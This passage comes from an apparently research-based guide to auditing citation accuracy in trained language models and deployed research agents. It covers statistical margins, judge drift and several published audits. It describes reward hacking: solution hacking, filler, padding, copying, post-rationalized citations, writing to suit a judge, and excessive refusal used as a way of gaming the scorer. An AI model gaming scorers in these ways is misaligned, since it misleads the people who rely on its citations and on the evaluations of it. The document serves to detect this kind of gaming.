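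Fiedler found this method the most reliable of those tested, provided that each model had its own labelled sample. It only partly corrected the biology comparison, where it put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Most versions assume that the team chose which answers to label without looking at earlier results. If annotators label extra answers because those answers look suspicious, the team has to weight them accordingly or leave them out of the average.

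Some teams want to filter out bad citations as well as estimate how common they are. Goo and colleagues set a filtering threshold using citations that people have marked as unsupported. With 99 of these, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score, and the filter flags every new citation that scores at or below it. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, although the filter may flag many good citations too. This guarantee holds only if the new errors are like the marked ones. Training tends to remove the easy errors, so a threshold set on the starting model will probably catch a smaller share of the trained model's errors.

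### Collecting human labels

Annotators should see answers from the starting model and the trained model in random order, without knowing which model wrote each answer or what score it received. They should judge whether the source supports every part of each claim and whether the answer left out anything important.

At least some annotators should start from the full answer rather than from claims the system has already extracted. In *GANDR* (2026), two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing an automatic citation checker's verdicts. The checker caught 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80.2% of those it flagged did need it. But the annotators saw only the claims that the system had extracted, so the test couldn't detect any that it had dropped.

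The number of answers matters more than the number of ratings. Roit and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 100 summaries and reported support of 56.6% with a margin of 5.6 points. That margin fits 300 independent ratings:

1.96 × √(0.566 × 0.434 ÷ 300) = 0.056

But three people who read the same summary tend to agree. If they always agreed, the extra ratings would add nothing, and the margin for 100 summaries would be 9.7 points. In general, if each summary gets m ratings and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the margin grows by a factor of

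√(1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

The raters agreed unanimously on 60% of summaries. If that rate applied to this model, ρ would be about 0.46 and the margin about 7.8 points. Rating 300 summaries once each would have given the published margin of 5.6 points. A sensible compromise is to label most answers once and a small subset two or three times to measure agreement.

The same problem occurs when one answer contains several claims. A single misread passage can make all of them wrong, so they aren't independent evidence. Khan and Bhuyan, whose questions produced up to seven claims each, therefore resampled whole questions. They drew questions at random with replacement, recalculated the result from all the claims in that sample, and repeated this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gave the confidence interval.

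Before collecting labels, a team should work out the smallest change it could detect. If the starting model's support rate is 60%, labelling 100 answers from each model gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 18 points. Detecting a 10-point rise with the same probability takes about 350 answers from each. Using the same questions for both models usually makes smaller changes detectable, because some of the variation between questions cancels out.

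### Testing for use

Human labels of whether a passage supports a claim don't measure whether the model used that passage, so the team also needs experiments on the trained model. The team can copy words from a claim into another passage and see whether the citation moves there, or change a fact throughout the retrieved text and see whether the answer changes to match.

Both experiments need unedited controls and a comparison with the starting model, which may have had the same habit. Khan and Bhuyan therefore calculated

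change due to training = effect of the edit on the trained model − effect of the edit on the starting model

Before running the scorer, they also wrote down their main outcome and which comparisons they would correct for multiple testing. This matters because an audit can produce dozens of measures. If training had no effect, a team that tested two independent measures at the usual 5% level would have a 9.75% chance of at least one false alarm. With ten measures, the chance would be 40%. Naboulsi found this problem in an earlier draft of the citation study, which had coded the training stage in two ways and reported whichever gave a significant result. The final version required both to be significant.

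Deciding in advance which outcomes to measure shouldn't stop a team from investigating surprises. Naboulsi's correction to the citation lookup wasn't in the original plan, but readers can see how much it changed the results because the paper reports them with and without it.

### Using language-model judges in an audit

Language-model judges can check far more answers than people can. An audit judge should come from a different model family and use a different prompt than the training scorer, and people need to check its verdicts on the answers under audit.

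Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for "solution hacking" in science problems, where a model reaches the correct answer by guessing or searching when the problem was meant to test a derivation. In one case, a model had to factor a 32-digit number into six consecutive primes. It estimated their size from the number's sixth root and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Similarly, a citation can look right because it supports the claim, even though the model didn't take the claim from it.

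Ren and colleagues built a detector in which three models voted on each solution. A model did not vote on its own solutions, which counted as flagged only if both of the other models flagged them. To develop the detector, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions without seeing the automatic verdicts. They used 180 of these to refine the judges' prompts and kept 120 for a single final test.

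The detector agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, while calling every solution clean would have matched them on about 65%. It missed 39% of the solutions that experts considered hacked and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. The share of hacked solutions it caught ranged from 76% in mathematics to 44% in chemistry. Each solution had only one expert label, so we can't tell from this study how often experts would disagree.

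Across 3,528 solutions from eleven models, the detector flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of each model's correct answers. Ren and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the detector missed a larger share of hacked solutions than it wrongly flagged of clean ones. But when hacking is rare, false flags can outnumber misses because there are many more clean solutions. At the measured error rates, the detector would overstate hacking whenever the true rate was below about 30%. The error rates evidently vary too, since the detector flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems and so can't have wrongly flagged clean ones at the measured rate of 17%.

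The no-self-judging rule also makes the detector more lenient towards the judge models' own solutions, including those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the 8.2% rate. Flagging a solution by one of the three judge models took two votes out of two, while flagging another model's solution took two out of three. A panel that included none of the tested models would avoid this problem.

Ren and colleagues also tested their conclusion by telling three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowing them to decline. With the strictest prompts, flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from flagged solutions. However, the same detector judged both conditions, so the same pattern could appear if the models had just become better at hiding shortcuts.

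A judge can also change during an audit, as Naboulsi's did. The records in that study had no timestamps to show exactly when. Naboulsi had the judge reassess 500 of the citations with identical prompts, and about one verdict in six changed. Nearly all the changes involved the label "unverifiable", and only nine citations switched directly between real and invented. An auditor can catch such drift earlier by recording the date and model version of every verdict and re-judging a fixed set of answers at regular intervals.

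### Audits of deployed research tools

Outside researchers can audit citations without access to a product's training reward. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents with web search on 130 questions. A program extracted each cited sentence, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A language model then checked whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

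| Model | Link works (%) | Right topic (%) | Facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Labs have since replaced several of these models, but the gap between the columns matters for reward design. A reward for working links and relevant pages would score nearly all of these systems highly, and only the support check clearly separates them.

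Support also fell as the agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts dropped from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models struggle to combine so much information. The scoring may explain part of the decline. The program checks each source separately, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages can fail on both citations, and longer searches probably produce more such sentences.

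The exact percentages are uncertain for other reasons too. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may not have been meant to cover them all. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the support judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts, and they give no margins of error.

Checking whether links work is easier, but it can also mislead, because a link that fails now may once have worked. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested each cited web address and looked up the failures in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified a failed link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, 18.5% of links failed and 13.3% appeared to be invented.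 For OpenAI's deep research agent, the figures were 10.1% and 3.5%.

A real page that the archive never saved would count as invented here. Sites that block automated visitors are a bigger problem. In a second test, GPT-5.1 often cited Reddit, which limits automated requests. Rao and colleagues checked some of those links by hand and then counted them all as working. Counting them all as failures would have raised GPT-5.1's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

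The published margins of error also look too narrow. The 13.3% for Gemini comes from 11,309 links, and its interval of 12.7% to 13.9% is what we would expect if every link were independent. But the links came from only 100 questions, about 113 per question. If links from the same question had a correlation of just 0.05, the margin would grow from 0.6 percentage points to about 1.6. Even the wider margin is far too small to explain the difference between the two agents.

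An audit's result can depend heavily on whether it counts partial support as a failure. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), two judge models read the titles and abstracts of papers that three models had cited in answers to biomedical research questions. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, GLM-5.1 marked 15.9% as not supporting the claim, and Claude Opus 4.7 marked 10.6%. Both judges ranked the three models in the same order. GLM-5.1 marked another 46.7% as only partly supporting the claim, and counting those as failures would raise its total to 62.6%. Some of those papers may contain the missing support in their full text, which the judges didn't read.

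Deployed tools can give different answers to the same question. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, submitted 10,000 questions to Reddit's AI search tool three times each and found that most of the variation between answers came from the posts the tool retrieved. An audit that compares a product before and after an update should therefore ask each question more than once on each version. Otherwise, ordinary variation in retrieval could look like an effect of the update.

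Once an audit has found unsupported claims, developers need to know where they came from. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such claims through three open research systems in which several agents pass text to one another. An agent may invent a claim, repeat an uncited claim from an earlier agent, drop a citation or cite only some of the sources a claim needs. Most agents made many of these mistakes, except those that summarised a single document. Training the agent that writes the final text on a citation reward may do little about errors made by earlier agents, and could teach it to find plausible citations for them.

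### Which test reveals which kind of gaming

| Kind of gaming | Test that reveals it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported details that the scorer accepts | Blind human labels on the trained model's answers | Errors too rare for the sample |
| Rare errors with very high scores | Human labels on the best of many samples | Errors the starting model almost never makes |
| Filler phrases | Scores before and after adding a phrase that asserts nothing | Filler that nobody thought to test |
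| Copying | Share of copied text, and support among the model's own sentences | Close paraphrase |
| Omission and vagueness | Number of supported claims, and reading answers whose verdict flipped | Vagueness present from the start |
| Padding with easy claims | Number of claims, and human ratings of relevance | Padding that raters find useful |
| Excessive refusal | Refusal rate on questions that the sources answer | Evasive answers that don't look like refusals |
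| Invented citations | Database lookup, with hand checks of both approvals and rejections | Real works that don't support the claim |
| Surplus citations | Checking support with and without each citation | Useful corroborating sources, which can look surplus |
| True claims missing from the source | Counterfactual sources given to the scorer | Cases where the source agrees with the scorer's knowledge |
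| Post-rationalization | Planted words, with an unedited control | Careful matching of citations to claims |
| Ignoring retrieved evidence | Changing a fact throughout the evidence and generating a new answer | Reliance on memory when the evidence agrees with it |
| Writing to suit one judge | Blind human labels, and a judge from another model family | Preferences that the judges and raters share |
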